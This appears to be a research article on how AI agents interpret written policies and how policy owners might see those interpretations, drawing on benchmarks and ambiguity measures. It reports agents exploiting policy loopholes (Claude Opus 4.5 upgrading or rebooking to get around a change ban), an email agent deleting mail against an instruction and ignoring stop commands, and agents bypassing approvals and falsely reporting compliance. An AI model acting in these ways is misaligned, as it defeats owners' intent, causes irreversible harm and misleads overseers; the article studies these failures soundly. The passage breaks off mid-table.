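# Showing policy owners how an AI agent has interpreted their rules

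## Written rules, intended rules and the agent's working interpretation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or issuing a refund, and picks the next action after each one. Organisations that use agents usually govern them with rules in ordinary language, such as a refund policy, a list of who may open which files, or a code of conduct. The agent has to decide what those rules require in each case. The people who wrote the rules normally see only their own text and, later, the consequences. Researchers and companies have therefore looked for ways to show these people how an agent has interpreted their rules before it acts on them. Some ask the agent to explain the rules in words. Others translate the rules into logic that a program can evaluate, or show the rule writers concrete cases and whole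 test suites.

### How an agent receives its rules

Customer service is a simple setting in which to see this happen. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, in which an agent works for an imaginary shop or airline. A second language model plays the customer. At each turn the agent either writes to the customer or calls a tool, which is a small function that reads or changes the company's database. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six of the agent's tools can change it, for instance by cancelling a reservation.

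The airline's policy is about two pages long and reaches the agent as a system prompt, the text that an operator places before the conversation. Tool descriptions can also contain rules. The description of the shop's exchange tool limits the agent to one return or exchange per delivered order and requires it to get the customer's explicit confirmation first. The designers also put some restrictions into program code, so an attempt to exchange an undelivered order returns an error. Many of the airline's rules have no such check. The policy states twice that the tools do not test whether a change or a cancellation is allowed, so the agent's reading of the text is the only enforcement.

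Many organisations have more rules than fit comfortably in one prompt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a banking version of the benchmark in which the policy is a collection of documents, much like a staff handbook. The agent has to search the collection for rules, and for some tools that are listed only there, so it can't be guided by anything it doesn't look up.

Anyone from a legal department to a single programmer may write an agent's rules. Claude Code and Cursor, two tools for writing software with AI, let users keep a file of free-form instructions for the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys such arrangements and finds four mechanisms in commercial products in which ordinary users write rules in plain language. The 13 academic proposals it covers all assume that someone more privileged than an end user,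 such as a developer or a security expert, writes the rules.

A policy owner is the person or body that wrote a rule and has the authority to settle what it was meant to require. The policy owner is usually neither the firm that trained the model nor the engineer who installs the agent, but research often blurs these roles. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) propose that a trusted developer or quality engineer test the agent before launch and correct its mistakes. This works only if that person knows what the organisation wants. For a refund policy, the person who knows may work in another department and have no experience with code.

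### Three functions

A verdict is a decision that a given action is permitted or forbidden in a given situation. Choi and colleagues take over from the study of access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what, the idea that a policy is a function which returns such verdicts:

policy: situations × actions → {permit, forbid}

A situation here includes the database records, the conversation so far and the configuration of the system. An action is one tool call with all its details filled in, such as cancelling reservation R123 with a refund. Three functions of this form matter when an organisation gives an agent a rule.

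- The written rule is the text the agent receives. As a function, it returns the verdicts that a competent reader would draw from that text. Where the text supports more than one defensible verdict, it fixes no single value.
- The intended rule returns the verdicts that the policy owner would give on concrete situations, on reflection.
- The working interpretation returns the verdicts that the agent's behaviour actually implements across situations, whatever the agent may write about the rule when someone asks.

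Choi and colleagues define concepts similar to the written and intended rules and study the situation-action pairs on which the two differ. They do not define a separate function for the agent's own interpretation. It needs one because an agent can consistently follow a rule that is neither in the text nor what the owner intended.

Engineers have names for two of the possible comparisons. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists specification and validation, which define a system's purpose, separately from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. Comparing the intended rule with the written rule is part of validation, and comparing the written rule with behaviour is part of verification. The owner is interested in the remaining comparison, between the intended rule and the working interpretation, because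 a mismatch there leads to an unwanted refund or a wrongful refusal. An agent can also reach the right verdict through two errors, when a clause is badly drafted and the agent misreads it as saying what the owner intended.

Only the written rule exists as a file. The intended rule consists of the answers the owner would give, many of them to questions nobody has asked yet. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) similarly observes that nobody can prove a software specification is what its author wants, because there is no further standard to judge it against.

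The working interpretation isn't stored in a file either. The system prompt contains the text of the rules, but two models can act differently on the same text. A model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, help to produce every verdict, but they contain no entry for this airline's tickets that an engineer could look up. A model's written reasoning covers only one case on one occasion. PolicyBank comes closer to storing the interpretation. It is a memory in which the agent keeps notes on when it may use each tool and revises them after feedback. A person can read these notes, but the agent still has to interpret them, so they don't directly show the verdicts it will reach.

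Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the system prompt and ran the tasks again. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, success fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. Yao and colleagues infer that the model's successes in the shop came mostly from common-sense use of the tools. The agent still had some guidance, because the tool descriptions stayed in place and some of them contain rules. Even so, the policy document was a mostly accurate record of what governed the agent on the airline tasks and a mostly inaccurate one on the shop tasks.

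Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can end differently on different days. Yao and colleagues treat this inconsistency as a separate kind of failure, so they report both an agent's average success and its chance of succeeding in all of several attempts at the same task. When verdicts vary, the working interpretation gives a frequency, such as "permit" in seven runs out of ten, instead of a single answer.

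People can therefore learn the intended rule only by asking the owner about sample cases, and the working interpretation only by running the agent on sample cases. Neither sample can be complete, because situations include whole conversations and nobody can list every possible conversation.

### Upgrading a ticket in order to change it

Whoever wrote the airline's policy seems not to have foreseen how two of its clauses interact. The first, under the heading for flight changes, is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Basic economy is the cheapest class of ticket. Other classes allow a change of flight as long as the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. The second clause, under the heading for cabin changes, is that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights", provided that the customer pays the difference in price.

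Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. May the customer upgrade to economy and then change the flight? Each step looks permissible alone, but together they produce what the first clause rules out. The rules can be read in at least three ways, all of which agree on the easy cases.

| Situation and request | What counts is the class now | What counts is the class first bought | No route around the ban |
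|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy ticket; change the flight | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| Basic economy ticket; move to economy for more legroom, same flight | permit | permit | permit |
| Ticket upgraded last month for legroom; change the flight | permit | forbid | permit |
| Ticket upgraded a minute ago in order to change the flight; change the flight | permit | forbid | forbid |

The cases in the last two rows could look identical in the reservation record. They differ only in the history and the customer's purpose, so a situation has to include the conversation as well as the database.

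The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a run on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, in which a distressed customer asked to move a basic economy booking. The benchmark expected a refusal. The model's reasoning first described the ban on changes as clear, then turned to the clause on cabins. It concluded that the customer could upgrade and then change the flights, which would be more expensive for the customer but was "a legitimate path within the policy". The benchmark scored the run as a failure.

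The scoring method explains why. Yao and colleagues designed each original task to have exactly one correct outcome, and a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with that outcome. To make the outcome unique, they ran trial conversations and rewrote the customer's instructions until they were certain no ambiguity remained. But the problem here was how two clauses of the policy combine.

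In its announcement, Anthropic called the model's solution insightful and legitimate, but added that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its author did not want. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, is more reserved. It classes the behaviour as exploiting a loophole and describes the result as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also records a second route, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. The model found both routes without being told to look for them, and the behaviour persisted across several versions of the model during its development. When Anthropic's testers reworded the policy to state that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification, the behaviour disappeared.

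So one company gave two assessments of the same behaviour, and neither came from a policy owner. The airline is fictional, and the closest thing to its intended rule is an answer key. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the policy's clauses and showed that the text does not settle the matter, so the episode is not a clear case of an agent misunderstanding its instructions. It does show that a capable model can settle on a reading that a policy's writers did not expect, and that they can learn of it afterwards from a transcript. At a real airline, the first sign might be a change in the quarterly accounts, possibly a welcome one, since the customer pays for the upgrade.

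The example is tidier than most real policies. Yao and colleagues deliberately simplified the airline's rules, and *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous retail policies, criticises the policies in earlier tests as short, clean substitutes for the documents companies use. But the same pattern also occurs in real policies. American Airlines' *Basic Economy* page lists these fares as non-changeable unless the fare rules state otherwise, but also offers paid cabin upgrades from 24 hours before departure. Longer handbooks contain more clauses, and the number of pairs that might interact grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

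### The argument for showing the interpretation

If the airline's policy manager had seen the agent's interpretation of the rule before launch, the manager could have approved it or changed the rule's wording. This is the argument for displays. A display is anything that shows a policy owner how an agent has interpreted a rule, such as a written explanation, a formula, a worked case or a table of test results. For this argument to show that displays prevent harm, five premises must be true.

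1. The agent has a reading determinate enough to show. This fails if its verdicts shift with the customer's phrasing, or from one run to the next, so that there is no stable rule to put on display.
2. The display is faithful to that reading, meaning that what the owner sees agrees with the working interpretation that governs behaviour. This fails if the process that generates the explanation or the formula differs from the process that generates the decisions.
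3. The display reaches the situations where a misreading matters. This fails if the owner sees only ordinary cases, on which a sound reading and a harmful one give the same verdicts.
4. The owner recognises the misreading. This fails if a wrong reading looks plausible in fluent prose or hides in an unfamiliar notation, or if the owner has never considered the case and approves whatever is on the screen.
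5. The correction takes hold before harm occurs. This fails if the agent misunderstands the new wording too, applies it to cases the owner wanted left alone, or has already acted.

The display prevents the harm only if all five premises hold. If each premise holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, the display prevents the harm in 0.9⁵ of cases, or about 59%. These figures are invented, but they show why strong evidence for one premise, such as an experiment in which explanations closely match behaviour, supports the whole argument only weakly.

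A display can be accurate and still not show how the agent has interpreted a rule. In the airline example, if the manager asks the agent to restate the rule, it might reply that basic economy tickets do not allow flight changes, but customers may pay to move to a higher cabin. This restatement is accurate, but it fits all three readings in the table. The manager's approval would therefore not change how the agent treats the next customer who upgrades in order to change a flight.

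## Misreading, ambiguity, gaps and slips

When an airline's agent pays compensation that the policy manager did not want to pay, the agent may have misunderstood the rule, or it may have understood the rule and broken it anyway. The rule itself may also have been open to two readings, or it may have granted the compensation by mistake. These causes need different fixes, and showing the agent's interpretation helps with some more than with others. They also bear on the first premise, that the agent has an interpretation definite enough to show.

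### Four ways to depart from the intended rule

Choi and colleagues call the written rule the specified policy and the intended rule the required policy. They define the gap between the two as a set of situations and actions:

gap = {(situation, action) : specified(situation, action) ≠ required(situation, action)}

If the set is empty, an agent that follows the text always does what the owner wants. Choi and colleagues sort an agent's failures into two types. In an execution failure, the agent does something the specified policy rejects. In an alignment failure, the agent follows the specified policy and so violates the required one.

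This sorting is too coarse for a policy owner. Misunderstanding a rule and never looking it up both count as execution failures, but a display of the agent's interpretation could reveal only the misunderstanding. The specified policy also gives exactly one verdict for each situation, while real policy text sometimes supports two. Separating these cases gives four kinds of departure.

- A misreading is a working interpretation that departs from an intended rule which the text expresses well enough for a competent reader.
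- Ambiguity exists where the text supports more than one defensible verdict on the same situation.
- A policy gap is a situation on which the written rule, followed faithfully, gives a verdict the owner did not intend.
- An execution slip occurs when the agent breaks a rule it reads correctly, for example by forgetting it or misusing a tool.

Choi and colleagues give an example of a policy gap from the benchmark's shop. The shop's policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product, such as another colour. If a chair arrives broken and the customer wants an identical one, the policy forbids the exchange, but the benchmark's answer key allows it. The table illustrates all four kinds with this rule. The three examples other than the gap are invented.

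| Kind | Example under the exchange rule | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The agent swaps a chair for a lamp of the same price | The agent's understanding of the rule |
| Ambiguity | The customer wants this year's version of the same chair, which may or may not be a different "option" | The text, once the owner has picked a reading |
| Policy gap | The chair arrived broken and the customer wants an identical one | The rule itself |
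| Execution slip | The agent applies the rule correctly, then orders the wrong item number | The checks around the agent |

If competent readers of the text would disagree about the verdict, the problem is ambiguity. If they agree but the owner disagrees with them, the rule has a gap. If the readers and the owner all agree and the agent departs from them, someone has to run the agent again on the same situation to judge whether it misread the rule or slipped. An agent that gives the wrong verdict every time has probably misread the rule, and one that usually gives the right verdict has probably slipped. This test can't be conclusive, because the working interpretation consists of behaviour, and a slip that happened every time would look the same as a misreading.

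### One clause, three diagnoses

The delay compensation clause in the airline's policy covers a customer who "complains about delayed flights in a reservation and wants to change or cancel" it. The agent may offer this customer a certificate worth $50 per passenger after "confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". May the agent also offer the certificate to an eligible customer who complains about a delay but wants to keep the booking?

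Choi and colleagues see a policy gap. They think the text accidentally ties compensation to a change or cancellation, when the airline meant to compensate any affected customer. Cao sees an ambiguity, because "after" can state a condition or merely describe the usual order of events. Sierra, which publishes the benchmark, revised many of its answers in 2026. Under the new answers this customer gets nothing, which would mean that the text was right and the old answer key was wrong.

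| Source of the diagnosis | Problem | Agent withholds the certificate | Agent issues the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Policy gap | Follows a faulty rule | Does what the owner wants |
| Cao | Ambiguity | Defensible | Defensible |
| Sierra's revision | Wrong answer key | Correct | Mistaken |

These diagnoses differ mainly over whether the answer key or the written policy shows what the airline wants. Choi and colleagues looked for tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and took the benchmark's answer key as the required policy. They acknowledge that benchmark maintainers would normally treat a conflict between the key and the policy as an error in the key. For example, under the policy, travel insurance gives a full refund for cancellations for health or weather reasons, but one answer in the key has the agent cancel an insured flight for a different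 reason. Choi and colleagues count this as a gap, on the theory that the airline meant the two reasons as examples. Cao considers the answer wrong on any reading of the policy.

At a real airline the manager could end either dispute with one sentence, after learning that the question exists.

A clearer case of ambiguity is whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight. Cao traces the ambiguity to the words "without changing the flights" in the clause on cabins. They can mean that a customer may change cabin only if the flights stay the same, or that a cabin change need not involve a flight change. Even the stricter meaning leaves this route open, because the customer can upgrade first, keeping the same flights, and change them afterwards. All three models that Cao studied identified the route in the policy. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the French company Mistral's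 Mistral-Large-3 treated it as permitted. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, replied that the restriction on basic economy bookings still applied after an upgrade.

### Auditing a policy for ambiguity

Cao wanted to know how much such clauses distort the benchmark's scores. Cao calls them policy loopholes, points where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text alone. This is close to ambiguity as defined above, but the term also covers text that is silent or contradictory.

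In the first stage of the audit, Cao went through the policy clause by clause, without looking at any agent's behaviour, and checked whether each clause covered the scenario, dealt with edge cases and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on an unwritten assumption. An AI tool suggested candidates and Cao made the decisions. In the second stage, Cao examined tasks that agents had failed. A task counted as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was ambiguous or did not address the situation, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision.

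The results fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Defect in the text | Example from the airline | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | Silent on the whole scenario | Cancelling and rebooking to get around the ban on changes | 4 |
| Silent on an edge case | Covers the topic but omits a boundary | Compensation for a customer who keeps the booking | 6 |
| Implicit precondition | Depends on a concept the policy never defines | When "the last 24 hours" begin and end | 4 |
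| Compositional ambiguity | Clear rules that may or may not work in sequence | Upgrading, then changing the flight | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules contradict each other | Whether the health and weather grounds limit the right to cancel or only the refund | 1 |

The catalogue therefore has 18 entries, 16 for the airline and two for the shop. Cao excludes the entry on insurance because its answer key is wrong on any reading. That leaves 17 loopholes and no valid example of conflicting clauses. One passage of the paper compares 15 airline loopholes with "only 7" that the current tasks exercise, but seven is the number of tasks, which together exercise five loopholes.

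GPT-5, Kimi and Mistral each attempted all 50 airline tasks and all 114 shop tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. They succeeded 37% of the time on the seven affected airline tasks and 51% of the time on the other 43. Their results on the affected tasks were also less consistent. For each model and task, Cao calculated the variance of the four pass-or-fail results, which is 0 if all four agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on the affected tasks, 1.62 times the average of 0.068 on the others.

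These averages need some care because the second stage looks for affected tasks among those with failed runs, which itself lowers their success rate. GPT-5 also accounts for most of the difference. It did 32 percentage points worse on the affected tasks, while Kimi and Mistral did about five points worse. Cao argues that the affected tasks can't simply be harder, since the strongest model's success rate would then have fallen least. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on seven tasks.

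Some of the failures also came from slips or technical faults rather than ambiguity. In Cao's case studies, Kimi broke off seven runs on the compensation tasks because of tool errors or missing data. Mistral failed one task three times by stating a restriction correctly and then violating it, and on another it twice accepted a customer's false claim to have gold status. So at least 12 of the 53 failed runs on the affected tasks involved such problems.

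The individual runs are more informative about the first premise than the averages. In all four runs of one compensation task, GPT-5 treated a change or cancellation as a precondition and explicitly told the customer so. The clause is ambiguous, but GPT-5 interpreted it consistently, and a display could have shown that interpretation to the manager. On a task about replacing a booking, its interpretation varied. In one run GPT-5 told the customer that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and in another it applied the same conditions only to cancellation with a refund. An ambiguous text may therefore produce a stable or unstable interpretation, and the owner can't tell which from the text.

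A strict reading can also lead an agent to do something nobody asked for. In one run on a second compensation task, GPT-5 concluded that it had to change the customer's flights before it could pay. It changed them and then issued a $150 certificate, the amount in the answer key. The run failed because in the answer key the flights stay the same.

Cao found no affected tasks in the shop, although its policy contains two ambiguities. One is in a rule that lets the agent call the order modification tool only "once per order", where it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts. This doesn't matter in practice because a successful modification moves the order out of the "pending" status, and the shop's software then rejects further changes. The shop's tools contain 32 such checks, and the airline's contain 18. The airline's bookings also keep their status after a change, so an agent can go on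 to a second step.

Cao proposes that an ambiguity matters only when a policy is too complex for program code to enforce. Cao acknowledges that comparing two domains can't separate the effect of a complicated policy from that of weak checks, because the airline has both the more complicated policy and the weaker checks. The explanation is still plausible, so an owner with limited time could first examine the rules that no software enforces.

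Sierra's revision of the benchmark changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified, but left the policy unchanged. Two of the revised tasks now have opposite answers on the upgrade route under the same clause. In one, the customer explicitly asks to upgrade and then change the flight, and the agent should agree. In the other, the customer refuses any upgrade, and the agent should not use the route. Cao takes this as strong evidence that the clause is ambiguous.

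However, the two new answers don't strictly contradict each other. Cao's proposed amendment would produce both with one sentence telling the agent not to suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer asks for it. This rule would favour customers who already know the workaround. An airline might accept that or find it unfair, and there is no way to tell which from the old clause or the revised tasks.

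### A rule lost during a long session

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost emails to an AI agent despite having given it a clear rule. Yue described the incident in online posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, and Goldman (2026) reported it for Fortune the same day in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer at home, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

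The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows the limit, agent software shortens the earlier part, a process known as compaction. According to Yue, the instruction to wait disappeared during compaction and the agent began deleting. Yue told it to stop three times within about three minutes, without effect, then ran to the computer to shut it down.

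Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete.

According to Windows Central, the agent admitted after the deletions that it had violated Yue's instructions, apologised, and said it had saved the requirement to its memory as a hard rule.

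If Yue's explanation is right, this was an execution slip. The rule was unambiguous, it expressed what Yue wanted, and the agent had followed it for weeks. If the agent had restated the rule the day before, the restatement would have been accurate and Yue would have had every reason to approve it. The agent's later admission is poor evidence of what governed its behaviour during the deletions, because a conversation about a lost instruction can put the instruction back into the model's context, and the model can then describe it truthfully.

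Yue's explanation may be incomplete. Yue had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and wondered afterwards whether one had survived. If so, two instructions may have conflicted. Compaction of old text also does not by itself explain why the agent carried on after new commands to stop.

### Slips under long handbooks

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests on a larger scale whether agents follow clear rules. The benchmark has 65 office tasks at ten fictional companies, in fields such as insurance and medical billing. In each task the agent receives a short request, a set of files, tools for email, chat and similar services, and a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages that experts adapted from real policies. Every task has its own version of a handbook, with different names, deadlines or amounts of money, so a model can't rely on a policy it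 saw in training.

Programs then check the result against 824 criteria, 28% of which test that the agent did not do something forbidden. The task builders revised any criterion that a correct reading of the handbook could not satisfy, so most failures should come from the agent rather than from ambiguity in the handbook.

In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, met every criterion in 36.2% of its attempts. Many failures were near misses. Allowing one failed criterion raises the older Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%, but the missed criterion was often an important control, such as a required approval.

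Panavas and colleagues read through failed runs and describe several recurring patterns. Two of them are slips, where nothing suggests that the model misunderstood its rule. In the first, a finance handbook required a manager's approval for open items above $5,000, but the approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the people involved, mixed up their identities in its reasoning, concluded that the analyst was the company's financial controller, and cleared the item. In the second, a pharmacy task, the handbook required laboratory results less than six months old. The result on file was one day too old, as its file name showed, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the case without opening the file.

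A third pattern is harder to classify. A human resources handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who was neither of them ordered one by email. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one run it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none, and went ahead. The search suggests that it had read the rule correctly, which would make this a slip. But it failed in every run, which suggests that it was treating an order from a senior manager as enough. The distinction makes little difference to the company, but if a display had asked GPT-5.5 who may authorise dismissals, it would probably have named the two correct people.

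Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Panavas and colleagues call the agent's self-report the least reliable part of the record. Distinguishing a slip from a misreading requires looking at what the agent did.

Panavas and colleagues believe that a handbook's influence fades as an agent takes more steps and reads more text. They infer this from reading failed runs and did not vary task length while holding everything else constant, but it fits Yue's experience. More reasoning did not reliably help. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by three percentage points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points.

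### Measuring ambiguity by disagreement

Cao's audit relies on a careful reader to judge whether a clause is ambiguous. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of ambiguity, DELTA, based on how much people disagree when they apply a rule to concrete cases.

Each rater answers two yes-or-no questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? Two questions are necessary because a rule may not clearly do either. If q is 1 for "yes, it permits this" and q′ is 1 for "yes, it prohibits this", the rater's verdict is

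verdict = (q + (1 − q′)) / 2

This gives 1 for a clear permission, 0 for a clear prohibition, and 0.5 if the rater answers both questions the same way. With x as the mean verdict of all raters, the disagreement on the case is

d = 4x(1 − x)

The formula gives twice the probability that two independently drawn verdicts conflict. If each is "permit" with probability x, they conflict with probability 2x(1 − x). This is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases.

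Suppose ten raters consider whether a customer who upgraded a minute ago may change the flight. Seven clearly say yes and three clearly say no. Then x = 0.7 and d = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84, which is high.

The same score can come from a different group. If four raters clearly say yes and the other six are undecided, the mean is again (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7, and d is again 0.84. Dong and colleagues therefore split d into indecision within raters and disagreement between raters. Indecision is four times the average of v(1 − v), where v is each rater's verdict. Disagreement is four times the variance of the verdicts.

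| Group of ten raters | Indecision within raters | Disagreement between raters | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven say yes, three say no | 0 | 4 × 0.21 = 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Four say yes, six are undecided | 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 | 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 | 0.84 |

A policy owner would respond differently to these groups. If seven people are sure of one reading and three are sure of another, the owner can pick one and rule out the other. If most people can't tell how the rule applies, the text probably needs a new sentence about the situation.

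Surveying people about every clause would be expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version in which language models invent the cases and replace the human raters. To validate it, they wrote 20 university speech policies, from vague to precise, and chose 20 real campus controversies as cases. Thirty American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The policy rankings based on simulated and human scores had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

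This is a moderate result from one subject and 20 policies, and it tests only how well the models stand in for people. We don't yet know whether a high score predicts real disputes over a policy. A score is also meaningful only relative to the chosen cases and raters. A refund policy tested only on easy cases will score close to zero, however badly it handles the difficult ones.

Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is worked less well than having simulated raters apply it to cases. The difference was especially clear on 20 artificial policies, ten designed to make raters agree and ten to make them disagree. Dong and colleagues designed the set so that how ambiguous a policy looked would not match how much disagreement it caused. Direct ratings put the policies in almost the reverse of the right order. Because the set was built to expose this weakness, it doesn't show how often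 the problem arises in practice, but it is a reason not to rely on an agent's assurance that a rule is clear.

The simulated raters, by contrast, ranked the ten policies designed to produce agreement as the ten least ambiguous. Luxi He and colleagues also measure how much a panel of interpreters disagrees about a rule, but they use entropy as the scale.

### Disagreement over a real return policy

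*DRIP-R* applies the idea of disagreement to agents that follow Amazon's public rules on returns. These rules require most items to come back in original or unused condition, but they don't define "unused". In one scenario, a customer wants to return headphones after testing them for about two hours.

The benchmark combines 40 such tasks with ten simulated customers of different personalities, which gives 400 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and a Qwen model from Alibaba each handled all 400. A case could end in one of seven ways, including a full refund, a refusal, a replacement or a transfer to a human. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%.

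Unanimity among four models is a demanding standard, and other figures are more useful for judging the first premise. The researchers ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios and compared the runs in pairs. GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome in 69.5% of the pairs, Qwen in 46.7%, GPT-5 in 34.2% and gpt-oss-120b in 28.6%. Two outcomes drawn at random from the pooled results of all four models would match about 20% of the time. On these scenarios, GPT-4.1 was consistent enough to have something like an interpretation of the policy, but gpt-oss-120b was too inconsistent to have much of one.

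Two features of the design make the agents look less stable than they would be in everyday use. The researchers ran a model three times on each of 60 candidate tasks, then kept the 35 on which its answers varied and only five on which they stayed the same. The simulated customer's wording was also partly random, so two runs of the same scenario could contain different conversations. Measuring the agent's own variation would require replaying the same customer messages each time.

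Human annotators marked the outcomes they considered plausible for ten of the tasks, without seeing any model's answer. They disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten, so the models' inconsistency is at least partly due to real ambiguity in the policy. When the researchers added a clarification for each ambiguous point, the agents' average score for adherence to the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

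Some of the variation followed a pattern. In all four models, agents told to be direct refused refunds more often than agents told to be very helpful. Anxious and outgoing customers also got slightly better outcomes than agreeable ones, although these correlations were very weak, at about 0.1 or less. No owner would write such a preference into a return policy, and a display that showed one verdict per situation would hide it.

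### What to show when the verdict varies

If an agent permits a flight change in seven runs out of ten, a display that reports "permitted" is wrong about the other three. The display could instead show the owner the distribution of verdicts. The formula for d also works with repeated runs of the agent in place of human raters, but it then measures the instability of the agent rather than the ambiguity of the text. An owner needs both measures because together they suggest what has gone wrong.

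| | Agent gives the same verdict every time | Agent's verdict varies |
|---|---|---|
| Readers agree about the text | It follows the rule or has misread it. Show the verdict. | It probably slips. Show how often, and under what conditions. |
| Readers disagree about the text | It has settled on one reading. Show which, and mention the alternative. | It has no single reading. Show the distribution and ask the owner to decide. |

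GPT-5's handling of the compensation clause belongs in the lower left cell of the table. A display could have shown the manager that the agent would refuse compensation to anyone who kept a booking. In the lower right cell, the first premise fails in its simple form because there is no single reading to approve. The display can still be useful there because it shows the owner that the text leaves a decision open.

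Estimating a distribution takes many runs. If an agent permits an action in seven of ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Seventy permissions in a hundred runs narrow the range to between 60% and 79%. Rare slips take even more runs to detect. An agent that gives the right verdict ten times in a row could still be wrong about a quarter of the time, and ruling out an error rate above 1% takes roughly 300 runs, all correct.

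A single percentage can also mislead. An agent that permits the change in 70% of runs might be choosing between two readings at random, or it might permit the change whenever the customer sounds upset, which is a consistent rule with a condition that nobody wrote. A tester can tell these apart by repeating identical conversations and then varying one feature at a time, such as the customer's tone or the length of the session. The display can then report the verdicts for each condition separately.

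The choice of conditions matters more than the number of runs. Yue's agent had waited for approval on the test inbox for weeks, and more trials there would presumably have shown the same behaviour. The agent failed on an inbox large enough to trigger compaction.

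## Explanations in the agent's own words and explanations inferred from its decisions

A policy manager who wants to know how an agent has interpreted a rule can ask it and get an answer in ordinary language within seconds. The answer also has to agree with the agent's later verdicts, which is harder to achieve. The manager can instead ignore what the agent writes and have an analyst infer the agent's rule from a record of its decisions.

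### Four kinds of explanation

A restatement describes a whole rule before the agent acts on it. A reason explains one decision the agent has already made. A contrastive answer explains why the agent did one thing rather than a specific alternative. An inferred rule summarises many past decisions. An outside method produces it, so the agent doesn't have to explain anything.

The table shows all four for an airline agent that checks only a ticket's current class. The agent would therefore let a customer upgrade from basic economy and change the flight a minute later.

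| Kind | Example | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "Basic economy tickets do not allow flight changes, but customers may pay for a higher cabin." | Whether an upgrade lifts the ban |
| Reason for one decision | "I changed the flight because the ticket is economy." | Whether a ruder customer would have got the same answer |
| Contrastive answer | "I changed the flight and did not refuse because the ticket is no longer basic economy." | Whether the date of the upgrade matters |
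| Inferred rule | "In 1,000 requests, the agent changed the flight whenever the ticket was economy or higher." | Anything the analyst did not record, such as the customer's purpose |

Every example in the table describes this agent accurately, but the restatement doesn't address the upgrade route. The other three could alert the manager to it. However, they explain decisions the agent has already made, so someone has to run the agent on invented customers before launch or wait for real ones.

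### Testing an explanation by prediction

A faithful explanation matches the agent's behaviour, even when the agent has read the policy in a way the owner would never accept. An explanation that quotes the policy word for word is unfaithful if the agent does something else.

The agent's working interpretation consists of its verdicts, so a tester can check an explanation by seeing how well it predicts them. The tester runs the agent on new cases and records its verdicts. A person or another model then predicts those verdicts both with and without the explanation, because common sense is enough to guess many of them.

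Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the comparison into a score:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It is 1 if the reader predicts every verdict, 0 if the explanation doesn't help, and negative if it misleads.

Suppose a tester has run the airline's agent on 20 new requests. A reader who knows only that the agent once refused to change a basic economy ticket predicts 14 of the 20 verdicts correctly. The table shows what three explanations might add.

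| Explanation given to the reader | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 | 70% | |
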